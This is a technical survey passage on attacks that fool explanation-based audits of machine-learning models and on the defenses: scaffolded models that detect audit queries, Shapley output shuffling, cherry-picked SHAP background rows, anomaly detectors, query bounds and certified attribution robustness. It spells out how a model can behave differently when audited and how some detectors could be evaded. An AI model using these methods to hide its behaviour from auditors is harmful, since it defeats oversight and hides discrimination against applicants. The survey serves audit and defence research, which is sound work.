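Multiplication may help an attacker who fools only one of the methods. Suppose LIME is fooled and gives race 0.01 and an unrelated feature 0.42, while SHAP correctly gives race 0.40 and the unrelated feature 0.01. The products are 0.0040 for race and 0.0042 for the unrelated feature, so the unrelated feature ranks first. A tiny score from one method makes the product small even when the other method's score is large, whereas an average would have kept race near the top. SHAP scores can also be negative, and multiplying two negative scores gives a positive product, so the sign is lost.

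### A limit on any detector

The results so far depend on particular generators and detectors. A short argument covers all detectors that judge one input at a time. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the explainer's queries, $R$ the distribution of real inputs, and $A$ the set of inputs the detector flags. Then

$$Q(A)-R(A)\ \le\ \max_B |Q(B)-R(B)|\ =\ \tfrac12\sum_z |q(z)-r(z)|\ =\ \mathrm{TV}(Q,R),$$

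where $q(z)$ and $r(z)$ are the probabilities of an input $z$. The inequality holds because $A$ is one of the sets $B$ in the maximum. The quantity on the right is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The best possible detector flags exactly the inputs with $q(z)>r(z)$ and reaches the limit.

| | Distance 0.9 | Distance 0.1 |
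|---|---|---|
| Most queries the attacker can flag while flagging 5% of real inputs | 95% | 15% |
| Fewest real inputs the attacker must flag in order to flag 95% of queries | 5% | 85% |

At 0.9, the attacker can fool the auditor almost completely and still discriminate against nearly everyone it wants to. At 0.1, it can't do both, because hiding the biased rule from 95% of the queries limits the rule to at most 15% of real applicants.

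A small distance is hard to achieve with many features because small errors add up. Suppose a generator gets everything right except that each of $n$ independent, normally distributed features is off by a tenth of a standard deviation. The distance is then

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt n}{2}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. That gives 0.04 for one feature, 0.38 for 100 and 0.89 for 1,000.

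Dependent features can be worse. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that their generators failed on Communities and Crime because many of its features are shares of one total, such as the percentages of different ethnic groups. If real shares always sum to 100% and generated ones sum to 99.7% or 100.4%, a detector can tell them apart by adding up the shares. The distance is then close to 1, even though every generated row looks plausible.

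The distance is also hard to measure. Thirty yes-or-no features allow about a billion rows, but COMPAS has only 6,172 records. Two samples from the same distribution could have no rows in common, and comparing their frequencies directly would then give a distance of 1. Training a detector to distinguish queries from real rows avoids this problem, but the difference between the shares of queries and real rows it flags on new data is only a lower bound on the distance. If a random forest fails to distinguish them, a better detector may still succeed.

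The bound also assumes that the model processes each query without access to any others. Suppose the distance is only 0.1 and the best detector flags 55% of queries and 45% of real inputs. A single flag is of little use to the attacker, but an explainer sends many queries for each explanation. If a batch contains 2,000 independent queries, counting the flags distinguishes it from 2,000 real applications with an error rate below one in 10,000. The model can then give innocuous answers to the whole batch. Counting may not be necessary, since 2,000 variations on one applicant look very different from 2,000 different people, however realistic each variation is.

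### Constraints and knockoffs

Constrained LIME lets the auditor set rules for permissible inputs, for example that nobody has worked for more years than they have been an adult, and samples only inputs that satisfy them. If 60% of ordinary LIME's queries break a rule that no real applicant breaks, the total variation distance between the queries and the real data is at least 0.6. The constraint removes these violations, but it doesn't make the remaining inputs appear as often as they do in real data, so a detector retrained on the constrained queries could still exploit combinations that are possible but rare.

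Knockoff imputation aims for a distance of zero. A knockoff $\tilde X$ is a synthetic companion to a row $X$, built so that for every set $S$ of features

$$(X,\tilde X)_{\mathrm{swap}(S)}\ \overset{d}{=}\ (X,\tilde X).$$

Exchanging the features in $S$ between the row and its knockoff leaves their joint distribution unchanged. When KernelSHAP fills in its unknown features from an exact knockoff, the mixed rows therefore have the same distribution as real rows, averaged over the people whose predictions it explains. In practice, knockoffs have to be estimated from data, and estimation errors increase the distance between the two distributions. A detector trained on the old mixed rows would miss those errors, so testing knockoffs requires retraining the detector, just as testing any other generator does.

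Exact knockoffs can also be uninformative. Suppose race and neighborhood each determine the other. A knockoff for race must be consistent with the real neighborhood, so it must equal the real race, and likewise for neighborhood. Every mixed row is then identical to the applicant's row, and every attribution is zero, even for a model that uses only race.

### What realistic queries measure

The July 2026 taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces failures of attribution methods, including adversarial manipulation, to choices such as the distribution of the queries. If that distribution is the cause, more realistic queries are the natural remedy. The retrained-detector tests support this on COMPAS and partly on German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime, where the features depend on each other most strongly. The taxonomy's planned literature search stopped at the end of 2024.

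Realistic queries also change what the scores mean. The taxonomy distinguishes a marginal value function, which fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, from a conditional one, which respects the dependence between them. The two agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a model predicts 1 for one racial group and 0 for another of equal size, and neighborhood again always matches race. For a member of the first group, the scores must add up to 0.5. The marginal version assigns all of this to race, while the conditional version assigns 0.25 each to race and neighborhood, because neighborhood reveals race. If nine features matched race in this way, race would receive only 0.05.

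A fully realistic explainer can thus weaken the evidence against a biased model even without an attack. It can also give race some credit in a model that doesn't use it. An auditor who counts how often race ranks first would have to allow for both effects. An evaluation that reports only a defense's success against scaffolding omits them.

### Attacks that work on realistic queries

More realistic sampling does not help against attacks in which the model never checks whether a query is realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja mention one such attack, by Dimanov and colleagues, who retrained a classifier so that a chosen feature appeared much less important while the classifier performed about as well as before. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) describes another, which exploits the averaging in Shapley values. The attacker wraps a scoring model that ignores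 gender and reassigns its scores within each batch to favor men.

Suppose a batch contains two women with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two men with scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The most aggressive version, Dominance, gives the men the two highest scores, 0.9 and 0.7, and the women 0.4 and 0.2. The batch average stays at 0.55. A milder version, Swapping, exchanges scores when a woman ranks directly above a man. A third, Mixing, favors men with a chosen probability.

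An explainer computes gender's Shapley value by comparing the average score when gender is unknown with the average when it is known. When gender is unknown, the batch contains both men and women, and shuffling does not change the average. When it is known, every row has the same gender and the wrapper does nothing. The difference is zero for every set of other features, so gender's exact Shapley value is zero.

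SHAP software departs from this ideal calculation and often detects the attack, probably in part because it can put rows for many feature sets into one batch. On German Credit, with a model that scored applicants only by loan rate, applying the Dominance attack to the whole batch made gender the top feature in 67.1% of explanations. When the attacker restricted it to the top 15% of scores, that figure fell to 1.7%, though gender still ranked second in 25.8%. The restricted attack would be enough for a lender who approves only the highest-scoring applicants. On graduate admissions data, the default Swapping attack favored applicants with research experience, yet both LIME and SHAP assigned that feature almost no importance.

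Yuan and Dasgupta tested ordinary LIME, SHAP and a linear version of SHAP, but none of the sampling defenses. Their argument should also apply to KernelSHAP with a generated background if KernelSHAP sends each feature set as a separate batch. Gender may get some credit through correlation when the rows are more realistic, but shuffling doesn't add to that credit because it preserves the average of any batch.

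The argument needs adjusting for Neighbourhood SHAP, which weights rows unequally. Moving a high score from one row to another changes the weighted average, so the attacker would have to shuffle among rows with similar weights. The argument also doesn't cover the LIME-based defenses, which fit a regression to individual answers. Ordinary LIME detected the stronger shuffles better than SHAP did, but LIME with a generator has yet to be tested.

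The attack's weakness is that it needs a batch. A model that receives one row at a time and keeps no state between queries has no scores to exchange. An auditor can therefore send queries one at a time, or send the same row in two different batches and check whether its score changes. Yuan and Dasgupta expect these consistency checks to expose many shuffling attacks, but not in systems that rank candidates against each other, where a score may legitimately depend on who else has applied.

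## Detecting manipulated explanations

Realistic sampling is meant to keep a scaffolded model from detecting an audit. An auditor can also keep the explainer's ordinary queries and look for signs that the model responds to them differently than to real inputs. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) proposes a detector for this purpose. The detector needs only the model's final decisions, such as "high risk" or "low risk", and doesn't require knowing the type of model.

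### Answers that don't fit their neighbors

The detector uses conditional anomaly detection, which looks for answers that are unusual for a particular input. "Low risk" is a normal answer in general, but it is suspicious for a defendant when the model rates all the most similar defendants "high risk". The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Collect real rows and record the model's answers to them.
2. For a new input $x$ with answer $y$, find the 15 nearest of these rows.
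3. Measure the distance $d_{\text{same}}$ to the neighbors that also received the answer $y$, and the distance $d_{\text{other}}$ to those that received a different one. If either group is empty, its distance counts as infinite.
4. Compute the score

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}.$$

The score is 1 if all 15 neighbors received the same answer as $x$, and 0 if none did. When only some did, the auditor has to summarize several distances in one number. The experiments used the largest distance among the neighbors that agree and the largest among those that disagree. Suppose one neighbor agrees, at distance 2, and fourteen disagree, at distances from 1 to 3. The score is then $3/(2+3)=0.6$, which looks fairly normal even though nearly every neighbor contradicts the answer. Using the smallest distances would give 0.33. In Carmichael and Scheirer's comparison of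 settings on Communities and Crime, the smallest distance generally performed better.

To test the whole model, the auditor scores a set of held-out real rows and a set of the explainer's queries. For each set, the auditor plots the share of scores below each value and measures the area under the curve. The test statistic $\Delta$ is the area for the queries minus the area for the real rows. For scores between 0 and 1, this area equals one minus the average score, so

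$$\Delta=\bar s_{\text{real}}-\bar s_{\text{queries}}.$$

The auditor raises an alarm if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold. Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used. Where the table gives two values for an attack, the first is for an innocuous rule that used one feature and the second is for a rule that used two.

| Explainer | Dataset | $\Delta$ without an attack | $\Delta$ under attack |
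|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| LIME | German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| LIME | Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| KernelSHAP | COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| KernelSHAP | German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| KernelSHAP | Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

A threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 catches all ten attacks with no false alarms. For KernelSHAP alone, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 works. The range is wider for KernelSHAP because its queries are more realistic, so an honest model's outputs on them look less unusual.

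The perfect result for LIME is fragile. Over ten repetitions, Carmichael and Scheirer measured 0.11 ± 0.01 for the clean COMPAS model and 0.12 ± 0.01 for the attacked models on Communities and Crime. If the values are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.115 would wrongly flag the clean COMPAS model in about three of ten runs and miss each of those attacks about as often.

The threshold range also comes from the same sixteen results it separates. An auditor testing a new model would have to choose a threshold without knowing what $\Delta$ an honest version of that model would produce. Three clean models per explainer are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, especially because the models in these tests applied very simple rules.

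The detector does not need much data. On COMPAS, its scores hardly got worse when it was trained on only 10% of the rows, and $\Delta$ became stable after about 1,000 queries.

### Removing the suspicious queries

The same scores can help repair an explanation. Before LIME or KernelSHAP fits its regression, the auditor discards every query that scores below a cutoff and generates replacements until the explainer has its usual number of queries that pass. The default cutoff is the 10th percentile of the real rows' scores, but the experiment settings list a fixed cutoff of 0.75 for this step.

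Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well each explanation ranked features the model used above those it did not. For LIME on COMPAS, an attack with two innocuous features lowered this measure from 0.31 to 0.10, and removing suspicious queries restored it to 0.31. For KernelSHAP on German Credit, removing them raised the measure from 0.12 to 0.27. For LIME on Communities and Crime with one innocuous feature, the sensitive feature ranked second more often after the removal but did not return to first place.

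Removing queries can also discard valid evidence. Suppose a model openly uses race, and LIME changes only the race of one applicant. With 100 features, the nearest real rows may still mostly describe people of the applicant's original race, so the model's new answer differs from its answers for those rows and the auditor discards it. This might explain why, on the clean Communities and Crime model, the procedure lowered LIME's measure from 0.21 to 0.16. But the corresponding figure for KernelSHAP rose from 0.08 to 0.20.

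### What the attacker knew

These tests used the scaffolding attack from 2020, and the attacker did not know about the anomaly detector. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that an attacker could respond by having the model detect when many consecutive queries cluster around the same person and give innocuous answers to all of them. They suggest shuffling together queries about different people, but report no test of this. They also leave out attackers who manipulate only some of the answers.

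Such an attacker would be a natural next test, because $\Delta$ depends only on averages. If a scaffolded model gives its innocuous answer to a random fraction $q$ of the queries it recognizes, $\Delta$ should move roughly in proportion to $q$. For KernelSHAP on COMPAS with one innocuous feature, that means

$$\Delta\approx-0.02+0.22\,q.$$

At a threshold of 0.12, the attacker could answer innocuously about 60% of the time without causing an alarm, compared with only about 9% at a threshold of 0.00. The 60% rate might be enough for the innocuous feature to rank above race, since the Shapley values of a mixture of two models are the same mixture of their Shapley values. For LIME on COMPAS, the limit at 0.12 would be about 5%. The detector may therefore hold up well in some settings, but an experiment would have to confirm this.

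This experiment matters because attackers in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study evaded all ten detectors tested by including the detector in their objective. Attackers have also manipulated explanations that defenders used to detect attacks on predictions.

### A biased choice of background data

A company can mislead an auditor without changing its model. SHAP compares the prediction it explains with predictions for a set of background rows, and the standard software samples only 100 rows from a larger dataset. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies an audit in which the company selects these rows.

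The auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone in the company's data, and sees that men receive higher scores than women on average. The company claims that the difference comes from legitimate qualifications, not from gender itself. To check, the auditor asks SHAP to explain the women's scores against a background of men. The attribution for gender is then

$$\Phi_{\text{gender}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_{\text{gender}}(z_j),$$

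where $\phi_{\text{gender}}(z_j)$ is the average attribution for gender when SHAP compares the women with one particular man, $z_j$. The attributions for all features add up to the gap between the two groups' average scores. For privacy reasons, the company shares complete rows for only $M$ people from each group. It selects the women at random but favors men whose $\phi_{\text{gender}}$ is close to zero.

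Suppose every man has a score of 0.7, but $\phi_{\text{gender}}$ is −0.3 for half of them and −0.1 for the other half. A random sample of these men gives gender an average attribution of about −0.2. A sample from only the second half gives −0.1, although every score in both samples is 0.7.

The auditor looks for this kind of selection by comparing the model's outputs on the shared rows with its outputs on the whole group. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, one for the shared rows and one for a random sample that the auditor draws from the full list of outputs. A Wald test checks whether the average output $\bar f$ of the shared rows is too far from the average $\mu$ of the whole group:

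$$\frac{|\bar f-\mu|}{\sigma/\sqrt M},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outputs. The auditor runs both tests on both groups and divides the significance level of 5% by four to allow for the four tests. On honest samples, this procedure raised a false alarm 3.8% to 5.0% of the time, as intended. With 200 rows, the average has to be off by about 0.18 standard deviations, or the cumulative distributions have to differ by about 0.16 at some point, before a test rejects the sample. Larger samples would reveal smaller differences in the outputs, but no sample size would help in the example where all the scores are the same.

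In real data, the outputs usually differ too, so when the company favors convenient rows more strongly, it shrinks the attribution for gender but also moves its sample's outputs further from those of the whole group. Laberge and colleagues therefore gave the attacker an objective that rewards a small attribution and penalizes a difference in outputs. They tried many balances between the two, ran the auditor's tests 100 times for each, and kept the strongest manipulation that the tests detected in fewer than 10% of the runs.

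The experiments included 46 attacks with 200 rows per group. On COMPAS and on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, the attack typically reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by about 90%. On Communities and Crime and on Adult Income, a set of US census records, the typical reduction was about 50%, but the best attacks also reached 90%. In one Adult Income example, gender moved from the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

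An earlier attack by Baniecki and Biecek did much worse against the same tests. It used a genetic algorithm to alter the background rows, but its objective had no term to keep them similar to the originals. The tests soon detected it on the marketing data and on Communities and Crime. They detected it less often on Adult Income, but there it reduced the attribution by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours. An auditor who had tried only the genetic algorithm could have concluded that the tests worked.

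The output tests failed when the attacker included them in the search, which counts as a proper evaluation by the standard of the 2017 study. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test their detector against an attacker that accounted for it, so its perfect detection rate is comparable to the output tests' success against the genetic algorithm.

Biased samples may still be detectable in other ways. An auditor with complete rows for everyone could also compare the inputs, and in the example with identical scores would notice that half of the men were missing. More simply, the auditor could choose the rows at random, but the company would first have to commit to its full dataset, for instance with a cryptographic fingerprint of each row. Otherwise, it could replace an inconvenient man with another who has the same score. The attack is also limited to versions of SHAP that fill in features independently,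 and it targets one feature at a time. In a preliminary extension to three related features on Adult Income, it considerably reduced the attributions of two but left the third about the same or slightly more negative.

### Queries needed to catch a false explanation

A customer of a remote service has much less access than an auditor. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a dishonest service to a nightclub bouncer who rejects people for their skin color but blames their shoes. The service makes its decision with a discriminatory model. It then constructs a fair model that makes the same decision for this customer, and explains that model instead.

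Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a customer can't detect a manipulated explanation from that explanation alone, because there is always a model that would make the same decision without using any forbidden feature. But if the service's decisions do depend on a forbidden feature, there must be two possible customers who match in every permitted feature but receive different decisions. Finding such a pair proves that the service gave a false explanation. Testing every possible input would find one, but is impossible in practice.

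To estimate how long a more realistic search would take, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit. They took 50 people who weren't in the training data and replaced one or more of their sensitive features with those of the other 49. If a decision changes with probability $p$ each time, the number of pairs needed to find at least one change with confidence $c$ is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

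| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

Le Merrer and Trédan report that 99% confidence requires 160 to 2,555 pairs, but the percentages they measured give those counts for 99.9% confidence. They also appear to have swapped the counts for age and employment.

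A single loan applicant could not test this many pairs, but an auditor with access to the service's software interface could. For comparison, Carmichael and Scheirer gave LIME 5,000 queries per explanation. The search is harder when a model rarely uses the forbidden feature. The percentages are averages over the 30 networks, and for sex/status the standard deviation (0.51 percentage points) was larger than the average. Some networks would therefore take far more pairs than the number in the table. A tester who finds nothing after 1,704 pairs has good evidence against a rate of 0.27%, but not against a lower one.

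The networks in this experiment also did nothing to avoid detection, so the published counts apply to a service that doesn't react to the test. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that a service could limit the number of queries or block suspicious users. It could also remember each profile and repeat its earlier decision whenever a new profile matches an earlier one in all permitted features. Real applicants rarely match that closely, so the service could keep discriminating against nearly all of them without the tester ever finding a pair.

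Testers who can't choose their queries have a harder time detecting manipulation. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received. They treat an explanation as a simple model that should match the real one within some region around the input, which covers LIME and gradient methods but not SHAP. To check this, the users need other people's data from inside that region. If a region contains one in a million people, a pool of 10,000 users will include on average only 0.01 others from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that smaller regions require more data, and argue that in high-dimensional applications the regions are often far too small for this kind of audit. They conclude that an auditor would need greater access, for example to the model's parameters or training data.

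## Certified bounds and what they leave out

A certificate puts an upper limit on the worst-case damage $M$ from any change up to a stated size, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Gradient masking can't make this guarantee look stronger than it is. Most certificates for attribution maps rely on random noise, as SmoothGrad does.

### From agreement under noise to a radius

Suppose a tester labels a pixel "important" if its score is in the top 10% of the attribution map. When the tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the image $x$, the pixel gets this label with probability $p$. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the mean of the noisy image from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which can lower $p$.

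The attacker does best if the noisy images that make the pixel important are the ones that become rarest after the move. Under Gaussian noise, those are the images that lie furthest in the direction opposite to $\delta$. The worst case is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with all the "important" images on the far side from where the attacker is heading. Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional normal variable, so this boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the center towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$ leaves a probability $p'$ of at least

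$$p'\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The pixel keeps its majority label as long as $p'$ stays above one half, which holds whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, this radius is $0.25\times1.28$, or about 0.32. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved the inequality for any score between 0 and 1, extending Cohen and colleagues' result about predictions.

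In the two-input network $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+5\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2-1)$, suppose the second input counts as important when its ReLU is on. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $x_2=0.9$, it is unimportant in 84% of noisy copies, and the certified radius is 0.1, exactly the distance to the kink at $x_2=1$. At $x_2=0.99$, it is unimportant in only 54% of copies, and the radius is 0.01. More noise would not enlarge the radius, because the label changes 0.01 away.

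The tester can't compute $p$ exactly for a real network, so they have to estimate it from samples and use a lower confidence bound. The guarantee therefore holds only with a stated confidence. If 90 of 100 noisy copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.78, and the radius in the first example falls from 0.32 to 0.19. If 9,000 of 10,000 agree, the radius is 0.31. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certificates for predictions typically take tens of thousands of noisy forward passes per input. For an attribution certificate, the tester has to compute a whole map for each noisy copy.

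### Certifying the top pixels

Levine and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the top-k intersection. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, sets a chosen fraction of the highest gradient scores to 1 and the rest to 0 for each noisy copy, then averages. A pixel with average $\bar h_i$ is certain to stay ahead of a pixel with average $\bar h_j$ if

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ge\bar h_j,$$

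where $\rho$ is the largest change the attacker may make. The factor of 2 appears because the attacker may lower one pixel and raise the other at the same time. If the $i$-th highest pixel is certain to stay ahead of the one ranked $2k-i$, at least $i$ of the top $k$ pixels remain in the top $k$.

Sampling error matters a lot because the guarantee has to cover all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image at once. With the 50 noisy copies recommended for SmoothGrad, each average could be off by up to 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too much for any useful guarantee. With 8,192 copies, the maximum error falls to 0.031. For $\sigma=0.2$ and $\rho=0.03$, a pixel with an average of 0.8 is then certain to stay ranked above pixels with averages below about 0.64.

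Levine and colleagues obtained useful certificates at $\rho=0.03$ on 64 ImageNet images. Ordinary SmoothGrad, rescaled so that each map's highest score is 1, gave almost no guarantee even with 8,192 noisy copies. The likely cause is that a few huge gradients push all the other scores close to zero, since capping the top 1% of scores fixed most of the problem. A variant that averages squared gradients did worse, with a largest certified overlap of 0.00023. In their attacks on CIFAR-10 maps, however, this variant was about as robust as a relaxed version of Sparsified SmoothGrad, so a missing certificate is not evidence that a map is easy to attack.

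### Labels for single pixels

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately, whereas a radiologist can't use an overlap of 80% to determine which pixels to trust. The method marks the top $K$% of each noisy map as important and the rest as unimportant. It certifies a pixel's label if that label has a probability above a threshold $\tau$, and abstains if neither label does. The radius is $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.10 at the default settings of $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$. The method needs only the finished maps, so it works with any attribution technique.

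The evaluation used 100 noisy copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%, so at least 89 copies must agree before a single pixel passes the threshold $\tau = 0.75$. If the 99.9% is to cover all 50,176 pixels of an image together, the simplest correction raises this to 96. The small sample also explains why almost no pixel passed at $\tau = 0.95$. If a pixel's true probability of agreement is exactly 0.95, all 100 copies agree 0.6% of the time. The test allows only 0.1%, so even unanimous agreement is not enough to certify a pixel.

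The experiments covered twelve attribution methods on five image networks, with 100 ImageNet images. For maps computed at the input pixels, the certification method could certify almost nothing for gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients or the gradient multiplied by the input. RISE and LRP did best. Certifying RISE takes a lot of compute because each map used 6,000 masked images, so 100 noisy copies require 600,000 forward passes.

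Maps computed at a network's last spatial layer received many more certificates, but they are coarse. On the transformer in the study, such a map has 196 cells, each stretched to cover about 256 pixels, so a certified region may show where an object is without showing which of its details mattered. On ResNet-18, gradient saliency and guided backpropagation at the last layer received nearly perfect certificates because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. Anani and colleagues detected this with composites of four images from different classes, where the two methods did no better than chance at finding the image that belonged to the predicted class.

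The labels also leave the attacker some freedom. With $K=50$, "important" means only that a pixel is in the top half, so an attack could move the most important pixel to the middle of the ranking without violating the certificate. At the edge of the certified radius, the label's probability may have fallen from 0.75 to just over one half. The attacker can't flip the label, but the procedure may abstain when a user runs it on the altered image.

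### How small the certified changes are

These radii limit the Euclidean size of the whole change to an image, and an image has so many values that tiny changes to each one add up. The table assumes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1.

| Change to the image | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Limit certified by Levine and colleagues | 0.03 |
| Default limit certified by Anani and colleagues | 0.10 |
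| Their largest limit | 0.22 |
| Rounding every value to one of 256 levels | about 0.44 |
| Changing every value by 1/255 | 1.5 |
| Changing every value by 8/255 | 12 |
| Moving one sharp black-and-white vertical edge by one pixel | 26 |

Saving an image in an ordinary file format can change it by more than the largest certified limit. Within the default limit of 0.10, an attacker could change only ten of the image's 150,528 values by 8 steps out of 255. The certificates are correct for the changes they cover, but attacks on attribution maps usually make changes roughly a hundred times larger. The non-additive attacks on smoothed explanations, such as shifts and rotations, fall even further outside the limit.

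More noise gives a larger radius, but certifying a distance of 12 at $\tau=0.75$ would require a $\sigma$ of about 18. Noise that strong would completely hide an image whose values run from 0 to 1. Anani and colleagues found that even raising $\sigma$ from 0.10 to 0.22 reduced the number of certified pixels for most methods.

### A cosine bound with a gap in its proof

Wang and Kong tried to certify the direction of their uniformly smoothed map, the average of a map $g$ over a ball of radius $r$. If the attacker moves the image by $\epsilon$, the old and new balls overlap, and only the parts outside the overlap can change the average. Let $V$ be the volume that lies in exactly one of the two balls, divided by the volume of one ball, and let $M$ now stand for the largest possible length of $g$. The smoothed map $h(x)$ can then change by at most $MV$. From this, they conclude that the cosine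 similarity between the old and new maps is at least

$$T=\frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2+M^2V^2}}.$$

The limit on the change is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A counterexample is $f(x)=|x_1|$, which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. Its gradient points left when $x_1$ is negative and right when $x_1$ is positive. An attacker who moves $x_1$ from $-\epsilon/2$ to $\epsilon/2$ leaves the prediction unchanged but reverses the smoothed map, so the cosine similarity is $-1$. The formula gives $T=0.45$ for this example, regardless of $r$ and $\epsilon$.

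The formula accounts only for changes at right angles to the original map. A change longer than $\|h(x)\|$ can reverse the map, so this argument gives no guarantee when $MV$ exceeds $\|h(x)\|$, which happens whenever $T$ is below 0.71. When $MV$ is smaller, the correct lower bound is $\sqrt{1-M^2V^2/\|h(x)\|^2}$.

The published values of $T$ for Integrated Gradients, presumably averages over images, are all below 0.71. On MNIST, with $\epsilon=0.5$, they range from 0.30 to 0.51 for an ordinary network and from 0.41 to 0.64 for one trained with IGR. On ImageNet, with $\epsilon$ between 0.5 and 2, they range from 0.17 to 0.30. Wang and Kong drew 100,000 samples to compute each bound, which took about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. They also attacked 200,000 MNIST images for each setting and never got a similarity below $T$. This is evidence that $T$ holds against that attack, but a certificate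 is supposed to hold without such tests.

In high dimensions, two balls share very little volume unless their centers are extremely close. On ImageNet, with $r=3.5$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the overlap is practically zero. A larger smoothing radius could in principle fix the method, but for the corrected bound to guarantee anything at $\epsilon=0.5$, $r$ would have to be at least about 144, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.37 to every value.

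### Bounds that also cover the weights

One certificate does extend to changes in the model. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) replaces each input value and weight with an interval and carries these intervals through the network's forward and backward passes. This produces an interval for each entry of the gradient that contains every value the attacker could produce.

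If $x_2$ can lie anywhere between 0.95 and 1.05 in the two-input network, the ReLU may be on or off, so the second score lies between 0 and 5. If the attacker can also change the weight of 5 by up to 2.5%, the upper bound rises to 5.125. If $x_2$ lies between 0.8 and 0.9, the ReLU is always off, so the score is 0.

This calculation needs no sampling and takes about as much computation as four forward passes. But the intervals are usually wider than necessary, because at each layer they combine worst cases that can't all occur together. The excess grows with depth, and Wicker and colleagues could not get useful bounds for networks as large as VGG-16. Their method also doesn't handle pooling or batch normalization, which most image networks use.

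They therefore trained small networks to have narrow gradient intervals by adding the intervals' total width to the training loss. The tests covered two financial datasets, MNIST and three sets of small medical images. On the medical images, they tested changes of up to 0.025 in every input value, about 6 steps out of 255, and separately changes of up to 2.5% in every weight. Attackers are usually allowed input changes of about this size. On images of blood cells, the share of images with a certificate against input changes rose from 0% to 73%, but accuracy fell by 20%. Accuracy fell by 5% for skin conditions and 3% for pneumonia.

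An ordinary network for pneumonia images resisted the attacks well but had no useful certificate. Certified training for predictions alone cut the average width of the gradient intervals on these images from 10.2 to 0.026, which agrees with Noppel's finding that protecting predictions also protects attribution maps. Training on the gradient intervals themselves made them about a hundred times narrower still.

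Under the certificates, an attack succeeds if the raw gradient comes close to a target map, such as a bright square in a corner. But software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so a faint square whose raw gradient is far from the target might look identical to the target on the screen. A network could therefore receive some of its certificates just because its gradients are small.

The weight certificate protects against limited tampering with a known, honest network. As Wicker and colleagues acknowledge, models that corrupt the gradient always exist outside the certified range. A lender that replaces its whole model is not bound by a limit of 2.5% per weight, and an auditor who has never seen the honest weights can't check whether the lender stayed within it. Smoothing certificates don't help either, because they can be computed for any model. If a scaffolded model causes an explainer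 to report that race is unimportant, a smoothing certificate could prove that this false explanation is stable.

### Certified predictions under an explanation

Some papers use "stable" or "robust" for a guarantee about the prediction rather than the attribution map. In these papers, the explanation is a set of features that is enough to produce the prediction on its own. Multiplicative smoothing (2023) certifies that adding features to this set, up to a certain number, does not change the prediction. Soft stability (2025) estimates how often the prediction stays the same when the added features are random. The survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes a related kind of explanation, which guarantees the prediction however the remaining features change.

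These guarantees help a user judge whether an explanation is sufficient, but they apply to a given explanation and don't limit how much an attacker can change it. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or belongs to a favored racial group, and an applicant meets both conditions. Either "income" or "race" alone passes the test as an explanation, because adding the other doesn't change the approval. An attacker can therefore hide the discrimination by switching the explanation from race to income, and the certificate will be perfect both before and after the switch.
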